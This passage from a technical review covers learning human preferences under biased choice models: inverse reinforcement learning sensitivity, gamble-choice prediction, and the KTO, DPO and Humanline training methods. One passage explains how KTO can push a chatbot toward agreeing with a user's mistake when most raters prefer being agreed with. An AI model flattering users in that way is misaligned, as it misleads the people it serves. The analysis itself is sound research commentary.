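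The averages support nearly the opposite of the abstract's conclusion. When both methods assume optimality, the network scores 5 percentage points lower than the exact planner. Letting the network learn the bias from known rewards then raises its score by more than 22 points. So the abstract's conclusion holds for people who almost never make mistakes, but most people make them more often. The table also omits the most interesting comparison, an exact planner that allows for random error, which may well have beaten the network.

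The 2.6% comes close to showing the impossibility result in practice. Without a rational starting point, the network found planners and rewards that fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were almost worthless. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted actions after they moved the walls. For the perfectly rational agent, the results were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward recovered |
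|---|---|---|
| **Network, learns without a rational start** | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| **Network, learns from a rational start** | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| **Exact planner** | 25.7% | 98.1% |

High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. Even so, the method that predicted behaviour best was the worst at recovering preferences, as Christiano's argument gives reason to fear. An analyst who chose a method by its predictions on new grids would have chosen the one that recovered preferences worst.

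*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of known rewards. It uses examples of behaviour with known rewards to train a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the same grids, the network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of agent, and always did at least as well as the version of Shah and colleagues' method that uses known rewards.

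They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Systematic errors were less of a problem than random ones, because a consistently wrong movement still identifies the goal once the network has learned which goals go with which movements.

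This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, since the network learned from known rewards. The method also works only if people behave the same way during training and use. In the main robot experiments, the simulator supplied the rewards for the 1,280 training tasks. With real people, the hard part is finding out what the rewards are. A researcher can pay someone $5 to reach a square, but can't be sure that money is all they care about.

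### When a small error in the model matters

Any model of how people choose, whether assumed or learned, will be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. For any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the analyst infers.

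In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means that they want low numbers, and θ near 1 means that they want high ones. If they pick 0.9, an analyst who assumes noisy rationality will infer that θ is probably close to 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it only about once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost right about how they choose. Yet picking 0.9 is now strong evidence that they want low numbers.

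Nobody is likely to have a quirk at exactly the number the analyst happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore also look for conditions that rule such cases out. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. Under these conditions,

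average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor or in the person's beliefs about what their actions will do. These limits can be very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95 in the model and 0.90 in reality, the limit on D is 100, which rules out almost nothing. The result guarantees that D falls to zero as the error in the model does, but an analyst can't use it to decide whether a model is good enough.

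Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then mixed its behaviour with nearly optimal play to make models of varying accuracy. The more closely a model matched the players, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the improved models were partial copies of the players' behaviour. Improving a partly correct psychological theory might not reduce the error so smoothly.

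### The loan that the model can't see

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes an analyst could make and still get the right answer with unlimited data. The results depend on the assumed model:

| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right best policy | When it ranks every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimality** | Only if the model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
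| **Noisy rationality** | If the person takes the best action most often in every situation | If the only error is in β |

Noisy rationality allows many kinds of mistake, as long as the best action remains the person's most common one. This condition fails in the tower task if points are the reward, because people usually built the lower-scoring tower. Calling an action "best" also assumes that the analyst has the discount factor and the effects of each action exactly right.

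In principle, even a tiny error in either of these can be serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions by how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard models, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

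For example, suppose a loan pays 910 now and takes back 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so an analyst who assumes 0.91 can add it to the inferred reward function without changing any predicted choice. But if the person's discount factor is 0.90, the loan is worth 10 to them. A loan a thousand times larger would be worth 10,000 and still not change the analyst's predictions. If the inferred reward function includes that larger loan, a robot that plans with the person's true discount factor may pursue it and neglect everything the person cares about.

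Errors about probabilities work the same way. A bet with a 1% chance of winning 99 that otherwise loses 1 is worth nothing on average. If the chance is 2%, the bet is worth 1, and raising the stakes makes the difference as large as you like. An analyst who misjudges how someone sees a 1% risk makes this kind of error.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small change in behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of preferences. For example, with β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time.

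### Whether the results conflict

Hong and colleagues give a limit on the harm from a slightly wrong discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that no such limit exists. Both are right, because Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the loan. Adding the loan changes no predicted choice, so many reward functions fit the data equally well. The probabilities stay the same as the loan grows, so c cannot be above zero.

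The two papers also measure error differently. In the example with A and B, the preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 differ by 0.02, so the squared error is 0.0004, even though the ranking is reversed. A small error by Hong and colleagues' measure can therefore be the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. The wrong ranking would hardly matter to the person in this example, since they barely care which option they get.

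Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails. However, Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, including enormous loans that no one would seriously propose. They accept that restricting the candidate reward functions can remove the problem, as long as the true one is still among them.

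Which result is the better guide depends on how flexible the reward function is. If the only unknown is where a spacecraft should land, the reward function cannot explain taking out a loan as a preference. A neural network that can assign any reward to any situation easily can, so anyone using one should worry more about the worst case.

An error in β that is the same in every situation is the least worrying, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the proportional error, so the limit on the loss from a 10% error is a quarter of the limit for a 20% error. The analysis also covers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, but only if some nearby reward function fully explains what they do. Many of the biases in earlier sections don't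 meet that condition.

An analyst can check for the more dangerous errors by repeating the inference with several plausible discount factors, such as 0.85 to 0.95, and several assumptions about what the person believed. If the recommended action stays the same, the exact values may not matter. If it changes, collecting more choices of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the analyst should measure the person's impatience and beliefs separately or rule out some candidate reward functions.

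## How much data replaces a theory of bias

A theory of bias gives a model a rough description of how people choose before the model is trained on any data. This helps when data are scarce, but a slightly wrong theory limits the model's accuracy once there are enough choices to learn how people behave. Choices between gambles are the best setting for finding the amount of data at which a theory stops helping, because researchers have tested theories and neural networks on the same large sets of human choices.

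### Giving a network a head start

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, trained a network on a theory's predictions before training it on real choices. The theory, BEAST, is a rival to prospect theory and has no probability weighting function. It assumes that people compare the gambles' expected values but also imagine possible outcomes, with four tendencies: fearing the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring whether they win or lose at all, and avoiding immediate regret. The researchers calculated BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems and trained the network to reproduce them. They then trained it on real choices in very small steps, so that it would keep most of the theory.

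The first test used data from a 2015 competition with only 90 problems, where the task was to predict how often people chose each gamble. An ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.074, equivalent to a typical error of about 27 percentage points. The typical error was about 10 points for BEAST and about 7 for the pretrained network.

Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 13,006 problems and an average of 16 people answering each. They trained networks on different amounts of it and tested them on problems held out of the training:

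| Problems used for training | Reduction in mean squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| **About 100** | 0.023 |
| **About 2,600** | 0.0009 |
| **About 5,200** | 0.0003 |
| **About 7,800** | 0.0002 |
| **About 10,400** | 0.00002 |

With about 100 problems, the pretrained network's predictions were off by about 13 points, compared with 20 for the network without pretraining. With all the data, both were off by just under 10 points. Some of that error was unavoidable because the choices of 16 people give only a rough estimate of how often people choose a gamble. Most of the theory's benefit had disappeared by 2,600 problems, and practically all of it by 10,400.

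These numbers are for predictions about groups. One person won't answer 2,600 questions about gambles, so an adviser who wants to learn that person's preferences will still need a theory, or at least data from many other people.

### Networks with different amounts of freedom

Pretraining shows when a theory stops helping but not which of its assumptions were wrong. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, looked for these by fitting networks with different restrictions to 9,831 gamble problems. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred:

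| Model | What the network could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected utility** | A utility for each payoff | 81.4% |
| **Prospect theory** | Also a weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| **Unrestricted** | Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

With little data, formulas written by researchers predicted better than curves learned by a network. The learned utility curve beat all the proposed formulas after training on about a quarter of the data, and the learned weighting curve did so after about a fifth, or roughly 2,000 problems. BEAST predicted better than every other model on small datasets but fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew.

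CPT also lost its advantage over the 1979 version of prospect theory as the amount of data grew. It predicted better with a few hundred problems, the size of earlier experiments, but slightly worse with more. This reversal fits Bernheim and Sprenger's evidence that the weight people give an outcome doesn't depend on its rank. It may also reflect that people sometimes choose a plainly worse gamble, which the 1979 version allows and CPT rules out.

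The learned weighting curve exaggerated medium to low probabilities, but much less than curves in applications of prospect theory usually do. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. Feedback may be another reason, since in most choices13k problems participants saw the outcomes after choosing, and people who learn from experience often give rare events less weight. Either way, an adviser who uses the 1992 curve to correct the laptop owner's choices may overcorrect.

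The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it is compared with. To find out what the unrestricted network had learned, Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model that chooses between two utility curves and two weighting curves according to the gambles on offer. It was right 84.2% of the time and needed less data. Only one of the utility curves shows loss aversion. One weighting curve is straight, and the other exaggerates small probabilities about as much as the classic studies suggest.

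The mild average curve could therefore come from mixing choices in which people weigh probabilities accurately with choices in which they distort them a lot. A single correction would then be too strong for the first kind and too weak for the second. If someone is loss averse in one pair of gambles but not in another, an adviser can't tell from the model's better predictions which choice reflects what that person wants.

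### How much is left to explain

A model may predict people's choices badly because the theory is bad or because the choices are hard to predict. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) describes a gamble that offered Swiss students a 95% chance of 20 francs. They valued it at 15.16 francs on average, with a standard deviation of 4.26. Any rule that predicts the same value for everyone therefore has a mean squared error of at least 4.26², or about 18.

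Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, allow for this by measuring *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error)/(naive error − best achievable error)

They applied it to the same experiment, in which 179 students each valued 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts that people value a gamble at its expected value. For the best achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts each gamble's average valuation in the training data. The mean squared errors on held-out valuations were 103.81 for the naive rule, 67.38 for CPT and 65.58 for the table, so CPT's completeness was

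(103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43/38.23 = 95%

Expected utility had an error of 99.67, which makes it 11% complete. Another formula could hardly improve on CPT on these data without using more information, such as who was answering.

This doesn't contradict Peterson and colleagues' results. The students valued one gamble at a time, and each gamble had only two outcomes, so no other gamble could affect its value and a rank-dependent model had little room for error. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that completeness depends on the data and on which features the models can use.

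A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, tested CPT for this by fitting it to random valuations that were constrained only to lie between the two prizes and to be higher for clearly better gambles. A theory's *restrictiveness* is its average error on such data divided by the naive rule's, so a theory that fits everything scores 0. CPT scored only 0.28 on two-outcome gambles, which means it would have fitted most such data well, whether or not people distort probabilities in the way it describes.

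CPT was more restrictive on gambles with three outcomes (0.57) and six outcomes (0.83), so a good fit there would be better evidence for it. The weighting function's curvature parameter improved the fit to real data a lot while adding only a little flexibility. A second parameter, which moves the whole curve up or down, added a lot of flexibility but improved the fit only a little. An analyst with few observed choices should therefore estimate the curvature first.

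Einsiedler tests how well CPT predicts choices without being fitted to them. With parameters drawn at random from a distribution based on published estimates, CPT kept, on average, 66% of the completeness it reached when fitted to the students' choices between possible gains and sure amounts. An analyst can therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit without collecting any choices. The published estimates suited losses less well than gains, so this approach is less useful for studying insurance or collisions.

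None of these measures can find a bias. The lookup table is 100% complete by definition but, like the table Christiano imagined, it doesn't show which choices are mistakes.

### Centaur

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the data-driven approach far beyond gambles. They fine-tuned a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the behaviour of people who weren't in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to some new situations.

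Centaur could be very useful to the insurer, who could describe a new leaflet in words and get a forecast without first deciding which biases matter. It is less clear how far the insurer should trust that forecast. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, reports that the data came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and quotes Binz as saying that other researchers still need to validate the model. The original language model may also have been trained on descriptions of famous experiments before Binz and colleagues trained it further. If so, Centaur's success on those experiments would be partly due to memorisation.

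The adviser gets much less from Centaur, because even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether the owner exaggerates the 1% risk or would really suffer from losing the laptop. Binz and colleagues also found that the extra training brought the model's internal activity closer to activity in human brains. That activity may hold clues about how people decide, but the training doesn't label which parts of it are preferences and which are mistakes.

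### Learning rules of thumb from comparisons

A learner can also leave the particular bias open while limiting the form it can take. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, do this for pairwise comparisons. They want to recover rules of thumb, such as ignoring a feature or caring only whether it passes a threshold. They start from five axioms:

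1. Complementarity: the order in which two options appear doesn't matter, so P(A over B) = 1 − P(B over A).
2. Weak transitivity: P(A over B) and P(B over C) together determine P(A over C), through a continuous function.
3. Codomain span: for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would reject in its favour with that probability.
4. Noninteractive compositionality: the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
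5. Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same is true except for a few "context" features, which can change how much the others count.

Cousins and colleagues prove that the first three axioms give every option a score, h, with

P(A over B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

where σ can be any suitable S-shaped curve, including the one in the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. The fifth is a looser alternative to the fourth, and lets a feature such as having children change the curves for the others. The learner estimates the curves from a person's choices. A flat curve means that the person ignores the feature, and a step means that they use a threshold.

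The axioms are less permissive than they look. One rule of thumb that Cousins and colleagues discuss is *tallying*, or choosing the option that wins on more features. Suppose three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Decades of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who tallies, choosing the option that is better on more features, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two features to one. No set of scores can produce this cycle. The model can represent tallying exactly if the person reduces each feature to yes or no, but otherwise only approximately. The model also cannot represent the kind of context effect that gave Peterson and colleagues their largest improvement.

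Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one study, 15 people gave about 383 usable answers each, and in another, 40 people gave about 330 each. The researchers also simulated five people who followed known rules of thumb. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers, and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
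|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned rules of thumb** | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| **Logistic regression** | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| **Neural network** | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| **Decision tree** | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model was hardly more accurate than logistic regression, which is ordinary comparison learning with one weight per feature. Its advantage was clearer for simulated people designed to use rules of thumb. But the model needed only 230 to 270 choices per person, far fewer than the thousands of gamble problems in the earlier experiments, though its task was easier, with four or five features that each took only a few values.

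The better reason to use the model is that people can read the result. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any who had waited more than six years, with some random error. The model's curves showed both thresholds, while logistic regression could only fit straight lines.

The curves for one real participant, P4, rose sharply between no dependents and one, but little between one and two. P4 mostly ignored past crimes and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. Predictions for P4 were right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

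Even such a detailed description doesn't show whether P4 made a mistake. P4 may believe that a parent of two has no greater claim to a kidney than a parent of one, in which case the threshold is a moral view and the reward function should include it. Or P4 may have used the threshold to get through hundreds of questions quickly and would reject it on reflection. Cousins and colleagues wonder whether their axioms describe how people decide or an idealised version of it. Unlike Centaur, their model produces curves that an adviser could show P4 and ask about, though they haven't yet tested whether people understand or trust them.

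## Prospect theory in the training of language models

An adviser could ask P4 about the thresholds in their kidney choices, but a company with thousands of raters can't interview them all. Two methods for training chatbots instead rely on prospect theory, a ready-made theory of human judgement. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) borrows the theory's reference point and curved value function, and Humanline adds the theory's account of how people distort probabilities. Both methods have improved chatbots in some experiments, but neither estimates how a rater is biased or removes the bias from the ratings.

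### Learning from good and bad labels

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that needs only single answers, each with a label of good or bad. Companies can collect these more cheaply, for example from thumbs-up buttons. As in DPO, the reward comes from how much more likely the chatbot has become to give an answer:

r = ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

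The two methods then use it differently:

KTO, good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β_KTO × (r − z₀))]

KTO, bad answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β_KTO × (z₀ − r))]

DPO, both answers: −ln σ(β_DPO × (r(good) − r(bad)))

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the current chatbot and the reference model. Prospect theory's x^0.88 made training numerically unstable, so the logistic curve σ replaces it. Both are steep near the reference point and flatter further away. The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable answers, replace the loss aversion parameter λ.

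Suppose a user asks whether to insure a laptop. A rater labels one answer good because it compares the premium with the average loss, and another bad because it just says yes. Before training, r and z₀ are zero. With both weights at 1, each answer has a KTO loss of 0.5, and the pair has a DPO loss of 0.69. Later, the good answer is 20 times as likely as it was (r = 3.0), the bad one is 50 times less likely (r = −3.9), and z₀ is 1. If β_KTO and β_DPO are both 0.1, the losses are:

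| | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| **KTO, good answer** | 1 − σ(0.1 × (3.0 − 1)) = 1 − 0.55 | 0.45 |
| **KTO, bad answer** | 1 − σ(0.1 × (1 + 3.9)) = 1 − 0.62 | 0.38 |
| **DPO, both answers** | −ln σ(0.1 × (3.0 + 3.9)) = −ln 0.666 | 0.41 |

If the chatbot had drifted so far from the reference model that z₀ was also 3, the good answer's loss would return to 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the chatbot to learn what specifically makes an answer good, because crude changes raise z₀ along with r. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios across the batch, and replacing a negative average with zero.

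On matched pairs with equal weights, the first training step pushes the chatbot in the same direction under both methods, but half as hard under KTO. The methods diverge later, when a label contradicts what the chatbot has learned. Suppose the good answer's r is 50 below z₀, perhaps because someone clicked the wrong button. KTO's push is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which has fallen to about a thirty-eighth of its maximum, so the label has almost no effect. DPO's push on a pair that is wrong by the same margin is almost twice as strong as at the start. KTO is therefore less likely to learn from mistaken labels, but it may also fail to learn from correct labels that are difficult to fit.

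### Results and ablations

In the best-known experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues started with Zephyr, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. They split each pair of answers into one good and one bad example for KTO. They also changed parts of KTO to see which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks:

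| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither method** | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| **DPO** | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| **KTO** | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| **KTO, only one answer from each pair** | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| **KTO, z₀ fixed at zero** | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| **KTO, with DPO's curve (ln σ)** | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| **KTO, with a straight line** | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| **KTO, bad answers count double** | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| **KTO, good answers count double** | 43.0 | 45.3 |

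KTO's lead of 13.5 points on GSM8K is very large for a change of loss function. But the two methods were within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming, and KTO did worse on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

KTO loses most of its lead on GSM8K when it uses DPO's curve. This fits the calculation above, since the gradient of ln σ stays large for answers that the chatbot gets badly wrong, while the gradient of σ shrinks towards zero. The straight line probably fails for a similar reason. Its loss has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it by making bad answers less likely, even if the rest of the chatbot's writing gets worse.

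The reference point also helps, both in this experiment and elsewhere. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to language models that don't write one word after another. In its experiments, a reference point shared across each batch raised the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points in three settings.

KTO also did better than DPO when people judged the answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues used each method to train another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, then asked workers to compare the models' answers with the dataset's own. The workers chose the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each. When GPT-4 judged instead, the gap was smaller (65.2% to 60.0%) and not statistically significant.

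### When raters contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain part of KTO's success with a theorem about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B. The ideal DPO chatbot then satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β_DPO) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)

With β_DPO = 0.1, the first factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. So if the reference model is more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A, the trained chatbot will still be more likely to produce B, even though the majority prefers A. A starting ratio of 100 to 1 shrinks to 1.7 to 1. With a 51:49 split, the threshold is only about 1.5 to 1.

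For KTO, A is a good answer in 60% of its labels and a bad one in 40%, and B is the reverse. With both weights at 1, the two answers' losses add up to

1 − 0.2 × [σ(β_KTO × (r(A) − z₀)) − σ(β_KTO × (r(B) − z₀))]

This falls whenever A becomes more likely and B less likely, so every update moves the chatbot towards the majority's answer, whatever the reference model preferred. The proof assumes that A and B are the only possible answers and holds z₀ fixed during each update. A larger majority makes the push stronger but doesn't change its direction, and the push doesn't stop at any balance between A and B.

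The guarantee depends on leaving out loss aversion. If bad labels count 2.25 times as much as good ones, as losses do in the 1992 estimates, the 40% who call A bad outweigh the 60% who call it good. KTO then pushes both answers down. Repeating the proof with these weights shows that the first update favours the minority's answer whenever the reference model gives it more than about 3.2 times the probability of the majority's.

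KTO's tendency to side with the majority helps only if the majority is right. Suppose response A agrees with a user's mistake, response B corrects it, and the reference model is 100 times as likely to produce B as A. If 60% of raters prefer A because they like being agreed with, DPO leaves B slightly more likely than A, while KTO keeps pushing the model towards A. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

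### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when outputs are labelled good or bad, especially when one label is much more common. When the feedback consists of comparisons, they expect DPO to do better if raters are consistent and KTO to do better if raters contradict themselves or one another. They think most public datasets contain such contradictions.

They also say that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's and that a β_KTO of 0.1 suits most cases. When one label is rarer, they recommend increasing its weight so that the good examples' total weight is between 1 and 1.5 times the bad examples'. For instance, with one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

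Recent comparisons by other researchers have found much smaller differences. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs of their own solutions to GSM8K problems, then tested them on new problems from the same set:

| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion** | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| **1.5 billion** | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| **3 billion** | 14.4% | 15.3% |
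| **7 billion** | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored badly mainly because they put their answers in the wrong format. Li also compared 20 versions of DPO and related methods, including KTO, running each five times at 1.5 billion parameters. KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, and no method was significantly better than DPO.

Li used the same learning rate for both methods, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. But Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments, including those in which KTO performed better. The training data may matter more. Li trained models on the kind of problem in the test, while Zephyr was trained on general conversations, so its maths score may have been higher with KTO partly because KTO preserved existing skills better.

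Results for code are just as close. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with both methods on programs that had passed or failed tests. Across seven reported scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice between KTO and DPO can matter more when a chatbot faces a new kind of request. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on safety ratings for questions about cybercrime and tested them on questions about violence. When training started from the pretrained OLMo-3-7B, the model trained with KTO gave safe answers 76.5% of the time and the one trained with DPO 58.1%. In another test, the model had first learned to imitate a larger model's answers to questions about violence, which made 95.6% of its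 answers safe. Further training with DPO cut this to 63.1%, while KTO kept it above 95%.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ratings of summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. When it had first been trained on both kinds of text, its summaries beat the reference summaries 68.5% of the time with DPO and 55.4% with KTO. When a larger model supplied preferences for news summaries, the rates were 78.5% with DPO and 83.0% with KTO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that preparing the model for the new kind of text matters more than the choice of loss.

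How well KTO handles lopsided data also seems to depend on whether good or bad examples are scarce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for lopsided data, such as when 90% of labels are good. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that a Llama model trained with KTO could lose 90% of its good examples and still beat DPO. But *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) tested more extreme imbalances. With 99% of the bad answers discarded, KTO still had a win rate of 48.3%. With 99% of the good answers discarded, its win rate fell to 22.6%, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. A developer with thousands of complaints and very little praise should therefore collect more good examples before relying on KTO.

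Developers have little reason to expect a large gain from switching between DPO and KTO on most comparison data. A developer who has pairs can start with DPO and try KTO if raters often disagree, tuning the learning rate separately for each. KTO is the more natural choice for single labels because DPO can't use them without first forming pairs.

### Humanline

KTO leaves out probability weighting because Ethayarajh and colleagues reasoned that people never see the full range of answers a chatbot might give, so the probabilities of those answers don't affect their judgements. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, argues instead that people form an impression of how likely a chatbot is to give various answers, and that training should follow this impression.

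Liu and colleagues start from the difference between offline and online training. Offline training uses answers collected in advance, often from other models. In online training, the chatbot regularly writes new answers, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Online training usually works better but takes much longer. They suggest that it works better because the new answers are closer to what people think the chatbot would produce.

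Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular online method, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To keep training stable, GRPO *clips* the probability ratio of each token (a word or part of a word). Once the chatbot has become, say, 20% more likely to produce a token than before the update, raising that probability further does not increase the clipped part of the formula.

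Liu and colleagues connect clipping to prospect theory in four steps:

1. They assume that people distort the probability of an answer according to the 1992 weighting formula.
2. A long answer has a tiny probability, p, and the formula then gives it a weight of roughly p^γ. This is the product of the weights of its tokens, so each token can be treated separately.
3. To imitate this distribution with answers from the reference model, training should reject a token if its probability ratio falls below a random threshold. The value of γ determines which thresholds are likely.
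4. If the thresholds stop varying, the rule accepts exactly the tokens whose ratios lie in a fixed range, which is how clipping works.

The last step weakens the link with human perception. In the third step, the threshold depends on a beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, where γ is at most 1 for most people. To make the threshold constant, the proof uses a more general beta distribution and lets both parameters grow without limit. Clipping is therefore a special case of the general sampling rule, but it doesn't correspond to a weighting curve found in people. The second step is also doubtful, because it leaves out the probability of more extreme answers. This may be reasonable for the best and worst answers, but it can't be for those in the middle, whose weights depend on everything ranked above or below them.

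Humanline makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. It regularly updates the reference model with the chatbot's weights from just before the latest training step, and it clips every token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the ratio enters the loss. A token that has become ten times as likely then counts as only 4.48 times as likely.

Liu and colleagues tested these changes by training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to follow instructions. The table shows how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, after a correction for length:

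| Training | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | 17.4% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| **Offline with Humanline** | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| **Online** | 22.5% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| **Online with Humanline** | 22.8% | 26.8% | 26.1% |

Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and Humanline closed almost all of that gap. With GRPO, Humanline also took less than a sixth of the time of online training. These gains are useful but depend partly on the correction for length. Without that correction, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training. DPO also beat KTO in every row, with or without the correction.

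The offline answers also have to be good enough. When Liu and colleagues trained a larger model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, Humanline DPO reached 67.5% with offline answers from a smaller Gemma model, about the same as the 66.5% from online training. With answers from Llama 3, it reached only 56.3%.

The next experiment used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small Qwen model learned to solve them with GRPO, either writing new solutions at every step or writing 64 times as many every 64 steps. The second schedule lets developers generate solutions while training continues, but ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse on it. With Humanline, the model solved 59.3% of the test problems on the second schedule, the same as with new solutions at every step.

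### Whether these methods model human bias

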